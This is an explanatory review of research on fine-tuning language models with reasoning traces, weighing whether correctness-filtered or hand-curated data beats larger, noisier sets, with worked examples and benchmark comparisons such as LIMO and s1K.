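# Do curated reasoning traces always beat noisier data? The fine-tuning evidence

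## Reasoning traces and the claim under test

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces trains a language model to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a person or a model writes before giving a final answer. Developers collect thousands or millions of traces, usually from a stronger model, and train a weaker one to reproduce them. Many first drop every trace that ends in a wrong answer, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". The claim that a cleaner collection always produces a better model can be tested, and most of the controlled experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

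### One problem, two traces

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, has a question about Chelsea, who splits 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags. One bag tears and half of its sugar falls out. How much is left? Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, print a solution by the Google model Gemma-2-27B-IT, which in slightly condensed form runs:

1. Each bag holds 24 ÷ 4 = 6 kilos.
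2. The torn bag loses 6 ÷ 2 = 3 kilos.
3. That leaves 6 − 3 = 3 kilos in the torn bag.
4. The total is 3 + 3 × 6 = 21 kilos.

The same model also wrote a trace that matches this one for three steps and then ends with 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. The arithmetic is correct, but the model used 3 kilos for each untouched bag, which still holds 6.

Chandra and colleagues got both correct-answer and wrong-answer traces by sampling 64 solutions to each problem and using a program to compare each final answer with the answer key. A correct-answer trace passes this kind of check, and a wrong-answer trace fails it. A correctness filter discards the traces that fail. The labels depend only on the final answer, not on the steps before it.

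Traces from newer reasoning models are much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes traces of hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), with passages where the model reworks an earlier line.

### Teacher, student and distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, here by training on reasoning traces the teacher writes. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) dates the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities across all possible outputs. If the teacher rates a picture 80% dog and 15% wolf, those probabilities give the student more information than the label "dog" alone.

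Distilling reasoning usually needs less access than that, because the student trains on text. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 and released them in January 2025, and many open projects have since used the same method. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes its general form. The researcher has access only to the teacher's sampled outputs, draws several for each problem, processes them, and fine-tunes the student on the results. Cleaning is one way to process them, so an experimenter can test the "garbage" belief by changing only the cleaning while keeping the teacher, the problems and the student fixed.

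### What the student learns from a trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that already exists and trains it further to predict, token by token, the text of example answers. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the trace, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $y_t$ after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. The probability of the whole trace is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a cost to minimise:

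$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training averages this loss over all the traces in the set. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the effect as making the trace a likely completion of the prompt.

A token the student gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each update raises the student's score for the token in the trace in proportion to one minus the token's current probability, so unlikely tokens account for most of what the student learns. In the wrong sugar trace, suppose the student would itself put 6 kilos in each untouched bag and gives the figure 3 a probability of 0.03. That token adds about 3.5 to the loss, possibly more than any other in the trace, and the update makes 3 more likely there. The 12 that follows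 adds little, because 3 × 3 + 3 equals 12.

No term in the formula measures whether a trace is correct. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes plain SFT as behaviour cloning, and *RASFT* (2026) notes that it imitates every token of one given solution uniformly, even though the problem may have many solutions. *HEAL* (2026) splits the loss into a sum over reasoning tokens and a sum over answer tokens, and in a trace thousands of tokens long, nearly all the terms are in the reasoning sum. A correctness filter checks only the last few tokens of a trace, but the student trains on all of them.

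Plain SFT has no mask to keep mistakes out of the loss, so developers who want to exclude them have to do so explicitly. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), some training examples contain a wrong first attempt, then a critique, then a revision. The method multiplies each token's loss term by a mask, which is 0 for the wrong attempt and 1 for the critique and revision. The student still reads the mistake as context but isn't trained to write it.

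### Why bad data might do harm

The argument for cleaning reasoning traces is that the training loss pushes the student towards every token, including the errors. Chandra and colleagues report that work on reasoning SFT commonly treats correctness as the main determinant of data quality, and that this assumption has shaped the standard datasets, whose makers either pay people to write solutions or filter model outputs by their final answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) identifies a further assumption, that correct traces from a stronger teacher must be better training data.

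One medical experiment clearly shows a student model copying a flaw in its teacher's traces. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 patient histories with the true diagnoses and had it write out the reasoning. The teacher was supposed to save the diagnosis for the end, but it often included phrases of the form "ground truth is X". A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on these traces was then tested on 2,000 cases without being given the diagnosis. It used the phrase in 33.9% of its outputs, and 89.1% of those named the wrong disease.

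The contaminated traces lowered accuracy, but by less than the copying rate suggests. The student got 2.7% of cases right when its phrase named a wrong disease, against 20.5% when the phrase was absent. Part of that gap exists because the wrong-disease cases were harder. A second student, trained after a text filter had deleted the phrases, did only about 8 points better on those same cases. Over all 2,000 cases, the deletion raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. A correctness filter would presumably have missed the contamination, because the teacher was given the diagnosis and nearly all of these traces would have passed a check on the final answer.

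However, Chandra and colleagues point to earlier research on noisy labels, in which large neural networks can memorise noise but tend to learn consistent patterns before they fit individual mistakes. If the mistakes in a set of traces differ from one another while the sound steps agree, the student may learn mostly the sound steps. The "ground truth" phrase was a single mistake repeated in the same words across many traces, so it is good evidence that students copy habits but weaker evidence about scattered errors.

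### Three versions of the claim

"Clean data trains a better model" can mean at least three things, and researchers have run a different experiment for each.

The most modest version of the claim is that clean traces beat noisy ones at the same number of traces. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Thoughts*, a project that builds open datasets for reasoning. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained a model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They trained a control model on 31,600 answers picked at random.

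A stronger version of the claim is that filtering helps even though it shrinks the dataset. Testing it requires comparing a model trained on every generated trace with one trained on only the traces that pass the filter. Guha and colleagues came close to this by also training a model on all 63,200 answers. Their design puts the filters at a slight disadvantage, because a filter that kept 50,000 answers still had its set cut to 31,600. They acknowledge that the unfiltered model also got more computation, since a larger set means more training steps unless the experimenter equalizes them.

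The strongest version of the claim is that a small hand-picked set beats a much larger, less selected one. Guha and colleagues also plot this comparison for one 7-billion-parameter student model, trained on two curated sets of about a thousand examples each, s1.1 and LIMO, and on far larger collections.

An invented example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a teacher writes 100,000 traces and 60,000 of them reach the right answer.

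| Comparison | Cleaner side | Noisier side |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | 60,000 correct-answer traces | 60,000 drawn at random, about 36,000 right and 24,000 wrong |
| Whole-set | 60,000 correct-answer traces | All 100,000, including the same 60,000 |
| Small-versus-large | 1,000 hand-picked traces | All 100,000 |

In the equal-size comparison, wrong-answer traces replace correct ones, while in the whole-set comparison they are added to them. If a wrong-answer trace teaches the student something, but less than a correct one does, clean data wins at equal size and can still lose on the whole set. The filter wins on the whole set only if the extra 40,000 traces do net harm. Real training isn't additive, though, and a student that has already learned what it can from 60,000 traces may show no difference either way. An equal-size win for clean data is therefore no reason to discard the wrong-answer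 traces, which can improve results on the whole set without being as useful as correct ones.

The small-versus-large comparison is further removed from both, because it usually changes much more than the share of errors. The thousand hand-picked examples may have harder problems, longer solutions or a different teacher. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about reasoning SFT are correlational for this reason. Changing the length of the traces, for instance, can also change their structure, the difficulty of the problems or the teacher. If the small set wins, the cause may have little to do with how clean it is.

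### Benchmarks and measurement error

Most of these experiments score the student on a few public tests:

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year across its two papers and a whole number as each answer.
- **MATH500** is a set of 500 competition problems, on the whole easier than AIME.
- **GSM8K**, the source of the sugar problem, has 1,319 test questions.
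- **LiveCodeBench** collects programming-contest problems by date and runs the student's code against test cases.
- **GPQA Diamond** asks graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student in Guha and colleagues' experiments, scored 24.6% on it before any reasoning training, about what guessing among four options would give.

All five evaluations grade only the final answer or whether the code works, not the reasoning steps. A student model that has learned bad reasoning habits therefore loses points only when those habits make the result wrong.

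AIME scores need the most care. The 2024 edition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a 10-point gap between two models in a single run is three problems. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model solves a different set of problems each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure looks more like the gap between a lucky run and an unlucky one, because the standard deviation on 30 independent questions cannot go much above 9 points, and the largest AIME 2024 value in their results table is 8.9. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a related training method, also gives 15 points as the possible spread between two seeds and treats a 3-point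 gain from a single run as usually noise.

Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large enough that two identical models, each run once, would differ by three or more problems about one time in four.

Averaging repeated runs makes scores more reliable. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which reduces a 5-point standard deviation to about 1.6 for the average. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight attempts per problem still had a standard deviation of 2 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used fifty runs of AIME 2025. MATH500 scores vary less. One problem there is worth 0.2 points, and most of the standard deviations in Hochlehnert and colleagues' table are under 2 points.

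Those figures cover the randomness of taking the test but not the randomness of training. Chandra and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with five seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points on MATH500, small enough to make a 4-point difference credible. They also report the best test score each model reached during training, which slightly inflates every model's score.

Averaging over more seeds does not remove every source of error. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, AIME 2024 problems appear in the text that some models saw before fine-tuning, and some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. Two students that start from the same base model share this advantage, but it may still hide the effect of their different training sets, so results on AIME 2025 or recent LiveCodeBench problems are safer. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model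 on five computing clusters, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points even after they averaged several seeds. A gap of that size between students trained on filtered and unfiltered data is therefore not meaningful unless both were tested on the same machines and software.

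## What makes a reasoning trace good or bad

A correctness filter guarantees only that a program accepted the final answer in every trace. People who call a dataset high-quality often mean something else. They may mean that the steps are sound and in a sensible order, that all the traces share one layout, that the questions are hard, or that the wording suits the student model. Traces can have any one of these properties without the others, so an experiment that improves one is weak evidence about the rest.

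A small problem from Chandra and colleagues is enough to separate them. If 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, how many lemons make 4 gallons? The answer is 3.

### Answers, steps and their order

Here are four invented solutions to the lemon problem.

| Solution | Final answer | Steps | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ÷ 4 = 8 batches, so 24 ÷ 8 = 3 | Right | Both sound | Clear |
| 32 − 24 = 8, so 24 ÷ 8 = 3 | Right | The subtraction has nothing to do with the recipe | Clear |
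| 32 ÷ 4 = 8 batches, so 24 ÷ 8 = 4 | Wrong | The first is sound, the second miscalculated | Clear |
| 24 ÷ 8 = 3. Also, 32 ÷ 4 = 8 batches | Right | Both sound | The 8 appears before its source |

The final answer is the easiest property of a reasoning trace to measure, but an automatic check can accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. For example, it accepts a trace that subtracts 24 from 32 because the result, 8, happens to equal the number of 4-gallon batches.

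**The precision of the steps** is the share of them that are correct. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, sorts the criteria for judging steps into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility (whether a step helps to reach the right answer). Groundedness and validity concern whether the step is correct. An ungrounded step misstates the problem, for instance by starting from 23 gallons. An invalid step does not follow from what came before.

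Human readers can judge reasoning traces, but slowly. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest wrong step in solutions that language models had written. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three readers could agree. The experts marked only the earliest error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, if a model computes x = 2 when x is 3 and then does correct algebra with the 2, the later steps could be called right or wrong.

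Automatic step checkers are cheaper and less reliable. Process reward models are language models trained to score each step. Some learn from human labels, and others from an estimate of how often a step leads to the right final answer. A model of the second type might well approve of 32 − 24 = 8, since the next line so naturally gives 3. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and a model with large-scale step-by-step supervision got the best overall result.

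*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. These catch miscalculations but not bad ideas. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for deliberately flawed solutions. For the lemon problem, the model divided 24 by 32, multiplied by the square root of 24, multiplied by 4, divided by the cube root of 4 and got 9.26. Apart from rounding, every calculation is correct, so an arithmetic checker would pass the whole trace.

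**Coherent order** means that each step can draw on what earlier steps have supplied. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a failure in which a step adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step has explained where the 42 came from. Shuffling a good trace produces many such failures while leaving every statement true. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria, because it depends on what a reader can fill in. Two groups that annotated the same collection of explanations disagreed about whether one needed the line "A part of something is present in that something".

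### Layout, consistency and the question

**Formatting** covers features a program can check without understanding the mathematics, such as a boxed final answer, code that parses, or one language throughout. A solution to the lemon problem that ends "so three should do" is correct, but a parser looking for a boxed number would not find one. The 9.26 trace ends with a properly formatted final-answer line.

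In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used several such rules to build a set of programming traces. They dropped traces that lacked complete markers around the thinking and the answer, contained Python code that did not parse, had more than one block of code after the reasoning, or were longer than 25,000 tokens. Guha and colleagues tried a filter that removed answers not written in English. None of these rules tests whether the solution works.

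**Consistency** is a property of the whole dataset rather than of a single trace. If half the traces use numbered steps and a final-answer line, and the other half use running prose with second thoughts, the student learns two styles even if every trace is perfect. Researchers can measure consistency by comparing step lengths or layouts, and can change it without changing the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a paragraph break after almost every phrase, while others packed several ideas into one long paragraph. They had a 72-billion-parameter model re-cut all the solutions into steps of similar size. This altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and they removed the solutions whose final answers had changed.

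**The quality of the question** includes at least difficulty and solvability. The lemon problem is solvable but easy. If the sentence about 24 lemons and 32 gallons were missing, nobody could solve it, but a model would still produce a fluent trace and a numerical answer.

Guha and colleagues measured difficulty either by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate each question or by having a model answer it and treating a longer response as a sign of a harder question. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, instead looked at whether models failed to solve a problem. They removed problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which much stronger models also had a low success rate. That left 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions.

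Failure doesn't prove that a problem is hard, though, because strong models also fail on broken ones. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5 on their tasks, which language models had invented, and discarded the roughly 36.9% on which its program passed no tests. They reasoned that such a capable model would fail completely only if the task was ambiguous or underspecified, but some of the discarded tasks may just have been very hard.

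### Fit to the student

A trace fits a student model well if the model already gives the text a high probability. The usual measure is the student's average loss per token on the trace before fine-tuning, or the exponential of that loss, called perplexity.

Chandra and colleagues report this starting loss for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student on solutions to competition problems. The loss was 0.86 on human-written solutions, 0.57 on correct-answer traces from the larger Gemma model, and 0.59 on deliberately flawed traces like the one with the square root of lemons. The student's geometric mean probability per token was therefore about 0.42 on the human solutions and 0.55 on the flawed traces. The flawed traces fit the student better than the human solutions did, presumably because a related model had written them in a familiar style.

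*Hint Tuning* (2026) attributes the mismatch between a student and a stronger model's traces to differences in abstraction level, notation and granularity (how much each step covers). *Beyond the Answer* (2026) adds missing steps, needless elaboration and unfamiliar expression, all of which can occur in a trace with a correct answer. It measures fit by giving a frozen model matched to the student the question, the evidence and a candidate trace, and it ranks the trace higher if that model can then recover the right answer. This is closer to testing whether the explanation works for the student, whereas starting loss measures only how familiar the text is.

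### What LIMO's curators looked for

Ye and colleagues' account of a good solution is one of the most detailed in this literature, and it isn't about correctness. They gathered solutions from official sources, human experts and several models, removed those with wrong answers, and then all read through what remained. They identified three traits in the solutions they judged best:

- **Organisation.** The solution has a clear structure, with more detail at the crucial points and brief treatment of the easy ones.
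- **Explanation at the hard points.** It introduces ideas gradually and spells out the key insight where a reader might get lost.
- **Frequent checking.** It tests intermediate results and assumptions along the way.

For one experiment they also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels. A level-5 solution is well organised, explains its steps and checks its work thoroughly. A level-3 solution is decently organised but sometimes skips a crucial logical step, and a level-1 solution lists basic steps with almost no elaboration.

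By these standards, "24 ÷ 8 = 3" is a level-1 solution to the lemon problem, even though it is correct. A level-5 solution would explain that 4 gallons is an eighth of 32, so the recipe needs an eighth of the lemons, and would then check that 3 lemons for 4 gallons and 24 for 32 are both 0.75 lemons per gallon.

Checking can catch mistakes, but a trace may contain a lot of checking that achieves nothing. The judging instructions in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) call for a middling grade when checks are shallow or mostly restate the answer. Ye and colleagues had already removed the wrong answers, so their criteria mainly rank correct-answer traces against one another. The high scores of the model they trained on LIMO are therefore stronger evidence for clear exposition and hard problems than for removing errors.

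### How well a right answer predicts sound steps

Chandra and colleagues audited some of their traces by hand, reading the steps in ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models, Gemma-2-27B-IT and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Traces audited | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, reasoning fully correct | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct answer, reasoning fundamentally flawed | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
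| Wrong answer, only minor problems | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning fully incorrect | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A filter that kept only Gemma's correct-answer traces would have kept four bad arguments and discarded six that were nearly right. With only ten traces, a result of four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the individual cases are more informative than the percentages.

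In one of them, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. How many programmes are possible? A sound method splits them by mathematics course:

1. With both Algebra and Geometry, one place is left for History, Art or Latin, which gives 3 programmes.
2. With Algebra but not Geometry, two of those three courses fill the remaining places, which gives another 3.
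3. With Geometry but not Algebra, the same count gives 3 more, for a total of 9.

Gemma's correct-answer trace begins with the same first case. It then considers "English, Algebra, and another math course", where the other math course can only be Geometry, so it counts the same 3 programmes again. It does this a third time for "English, Geometry, and another math course", then adds 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. The model counted three programmes three times each and missed the other six. The total is right only because there are as many ways to choose two courses from three as to choose one. With a seventh course, such as Music, this method would give 12 instead of the correct 16.

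Gemma's wrong-answer trace for the same question uses the sound method, with the right three cases, but it counts 6 ways to choose two courses from three instead of 3 and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. A correctness filter would discard this trace, despite its right plan, and keep the one that double-counts.

In another pair, the problem is a long nested sum whose value is 4002. Both traces make the same invalid subtraction and conclude that half the sum is 1001 + ½ × 2001. One trace correctly evaluates this as 2001.5 and doubles it to get 4003, which is wrong. The other miscalculates it as 2001 and doubles that to get 4002, so it passes the check because of its additional mistake.

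ProcessBench has much firmer numbers on how often solutions with correct answers contain at least one wrong step. Zheng and colleagues had experts check 200 correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 500 for each of three harder collections.

| Source of problems | Correct-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% |
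| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so current teachers probably do better on the same problems. The trend with difficulty matters more here, because developers now favour hard questions for reasoning data, and the answer check is least informative on those. The check's errors are also lopsided, because it almost never discards a flawless trace. Fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong final answer but no wrong step that the experts could find. However, many of the traces it discards contain only one mistake.

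In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student fine-tuned on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. They kept solutions that ended in the correct option, and for the remaining 4.3% they showed the teacher the answer first. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but when another AI model judged the student's reasoning steps one at a time, the share it flagged as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%.

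The flagged share rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, so wrong answers don't explain the rise. The overall rise ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points across the AI judges and prompts that the team used. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them each found a gap of about 13 points.

Even the final answer can be uncertain. Wu and colleagues had no answer key for their invented programming tasks, so they ran several candidate programs on the same test inputs and treated the most common output as correct. They then selected the program that agreed best with those outputs, giving more weight to larger inputs. They audited 150 tasks by hand and found that 90.0% of the tasks were well-defined and 87.3% of the selected solutions were correct. When they applied the same procedure to 500 real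 contest problems with known tests, 85% of the selected solutions passed every test.

The voted test outputs were also 87.3% correct, and 94% of the incorrect ones came from tasks that never specified an input and output format, which produced tests expecting an empty output. The team added a rule to remove these cases before building the final training set, so that set should be cleaner than the audited sample. The audit covered only the programs, and the reasoning that led to them may contain further errors.

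### Quality fixed before training, or after

Guha and colleagues set aside these definitions and judge a dataset by its results: "The best dataset is the one that produces the highest-performing model." This suits their purpose, which was to build a strong open model. But it can't support the claim that higher-quality data trains better models, because it makes that claim true by definition. If a dataset full of nonsensical traces trained the stronger student, it would count as the better dataset.

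The same circular reasoning can be less obvious. Guha and colleagues trained a separate student on each of many sources of programming questions and found a 17.2-point gap in average score between the best source and the worst. They attribute the gap to question quality, but the comparison measured that quality only through the students' scores. The gap therefore shows that the choice of source matters, but not which property of the questions was responsible.

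Someone who believes that clean data always wins could defend the claim in the same way, by saying that any noisier set that trained a better student must have been higher quality in some other respect, perhaps fit. To test the claim, a researcher has to score the traces by a rule chosen in advance, train on the high-scoring and low-scoring ones with everything else equal, and accept the result. Correctness filters and Guha and colleagues' difficulty ratings are rules of this kind. So are LIMO's five levels, since the curators graded the solutions on their reasoning before any student trained on them.

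Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, mostly meet it too, although by "quality" they mean difficulty and diversity, not freedom from errors. Both of their datasets already excluded wrong-answer traces. They estimate difficulty and diversity from the student's loss on the opening of each trace.

1. For difficulty, they add random noise to the student's parameters until its loss on the first 100 tokens is two to three times higher. In those tokens the trace usually restates the problem. They keep the traces whose loss is high under this noise and drop the rest as easy.
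2. For diversity, they shift the parameters by several different amounts in the direction that fine-tuning would move them, and record the loss on the first 1,000 tokens each time. They group traces with similar loss patterns and take a few from each group.

The difficulty score has some independent support, since it tracked another AI model's difficulty ratings more closely than response length did. The scores are also computed before the final training run, so the method could have lost to its rivals. It beat the next-best selection method by up to 1.1 points with one student model and up to 1.7 with another, averaged over ten medical tests. A little circularity remains, because some settings, such as using 1,000 tokens to pick traces within a group, are the ones that gave the best test results.

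Jin and colleagues prefer traces with a high loss, while Chandra and colleagues treat a low starting loss as a sign of good training data. The measures differ because one uses a deliberately perturbed student model and covers only the opening of the trace. Still, a team selecting for quality with one measure could easily discard traces that a team using the other would keep.

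## Small curated datasets compared with large ones

In early 2025, two research groups reported that about a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to teach a model to reason, and that training on far larger datasets gave worse or only slightly better results. These findings are the best evidence for the strongest version of the claim, that a small hand-picked dataset beats a much larger, loosely selected one. How well they support it depends on what else differed between the small and large datasets.

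### The case for 817 examples

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 817 examples of LIMO. For comparison, they trained the same model on two larger datasets. One was OpenThoughts-114k, which has about 114,000 examples with reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. The other was a random sample of 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions, each with a written-out solution.

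| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO, 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

The LIMO student beat both comparison models on all ten tests. Four of those tests are in Chinese and LIMO contains no Chinese problems, so the student had learned more than the style of the test questions. Its lead over the OpenThoughts student on AIME is only about two problems in thirty, although Ye and colleagues averaged sixteen attempts per problem. The 14-point lead on MATH500 is much too large to be due to chance.

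Ye and colleagues attribute the result to what the student model learned in pretraining. By their figures, Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, about twice the whole training set of Llama 2. They propose that recent models already have the knowledge they need, and that a few hundred good demonstrations show them how to use it in long chains of reasoning. If so, extra examples add little, and careless ones can teach bad habits.

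### What the larger sets contained

The student model trained on NuminaMath scored 10 points below the original model on AIME, which looks like the clearest case of bad data doing harm. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning, but NuminaMath also contains a different kind of text: conventional step-by-step solutions rather than the long, self-revising traces of a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1.

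*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two explanations. Its full pool contained 59,029 questions, 30,660 of them from NuminaMath, each with a new trace written by Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 after training on the whole pool. This isn't a controlled comparison, because nearly half of the questions came from other sources. Still, the two students shared a starting model and a main source of questions, so the 47-point gap between them suggests that the kind of solution mattered far more than how carefully the problems were chosen.

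OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces. But it doesn't contain many wrong answers, because Guha and colleagues automatically checked its mathematics and code answers and removed the traces that failed. LIMO's curators removed wrong answers too, so the comparison is of almost no use for measuring the effect of errors. Ye and colleagues suspect that unfocused problem selection explains the gap, and the larger set does mix about 89,000 mathematics examples with code, science and puzzles.

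The size of LIMO's lead also depends on who trained and tested the models. *Input-Time Scaling* (Huang and Guo, 2025) lists scores for OpenThinker-32B, which the OpenThoughts project trained from the same Qwen model on the same 114,000 examples. It scores 68.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 56.7% and 86.6% for LIMO's student, and the two tie at 49.3% on AIME 2025. Differences in test software may account for some of this. Also, when a long output from LIMO's student fell into repetition, Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer. They don't say whether they did the same for the rival students.

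### Five levels of solution, three levels of difficulty

Ye and colleagues' smaller experiments are better controlled than their headline comparison because each changed only one part of the data. In the experiment on solutions, they sorted the available solutions to 500 LIMO problems into the five levels described earlier and trained a separate student on each level. The student trained on level-5 solutions beat the one trained on level 1 by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500, and scores fell with each lower level.

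The number of examples and the problems were the same at every level, but the length was not. Ye and colleagues measured how much each student wrote when it answered test questions:

| Level of training solutions | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 230 |
| 2 | 445 |
| 3 | 4,956 |
| 4 | 4,727 |
| 5 | 5,290 |

The answers become eleven times longer between levels 2 and 3, and words like "since" and "thus" give way to "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The low levels were probably ordinary written solutions and the high levels mostly traces from reasoning models, so much of the 15-point gap may come from the student learning to think at length. The drop from level 5 to level 3 is better evidence that care matters, because those students wrote answers of about equal length. But the levels rank answers by explanation and self-checking, not by freedom from mistakes.

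The experiment on difficulty used three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from the MATH competition collection, harder ones from the same collection, and past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1 generated all the solutions. The student model trained on past AIME problems reached 51.5% on AIME 2024, a gain of 16% according to Ye and colleagues. It also did best on MATH500, with 91.2%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because harder problems produce longer traces and past AIME problems resemble the AIME test.

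The student that scored 51.5% was trained on 500 solutions that nobody had hand-picked for organisation or clarity, yet it came within about six points, or two problems, of the student trained on all of LIMO. A strong teacher and hard questions therefore seem to account for most of LIMO's gain on this test.

### A thousand examples from a pool of 59,000

Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of small against large, because the small set came out of the large one and a single teacher wrote every trace. They built their set, s1K, in stages:

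1. They dropped questions on which the Gemini service returned an error and examples with formatting faults, such as references to missing images. That left 51,581.
2. They picked 384 examples from sources they trusted, mainly correct Gemini solutions to AIME and GPQA questions and long correct solutions to MATH problems.
3. From the rest they removed every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve. That left a pool of 24,496.
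4. They filled the remaining places by repeatedly choosing a subject area at random and drawing a question from it, with a strong preference for long traces.

The procedure doesn't check whether traces outside the trusted 384 reach the right answer. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the finished set and judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. If all 384 trusted traces passed, only about 150 of the other 616 did, roughly a quarter. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this on purpose because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning rather than entirely correct solutions. Measured by correctness, one of the two best-known small "quality" datasets is much noisier than the 114,000 examples of OpenThoughts.

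They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K, on other selections of a thousand and on the entire pool.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Selection helped when the datasets were the same size. The model trained on s1K solved 15 AIME problems, compared with 11 for a model trained on 1,000 random traces and 8 for one trained on 1,000 traces spread across subjects. It also beat both on the other tests, by smaller margins. A model trained on the 1,000 longest traces did better than the s1K model on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) but worse on MATH500 (90.4%).

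The model trained on the whole pool solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on s1K, the curated selection. This is effectively a tie, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the whole pool. The 58,000 examples that the curators rejected did no detectable harm but added little. The benefit of curation was lower compute use, with training taking 7 GPU hours on s1K and 394 on the pool.

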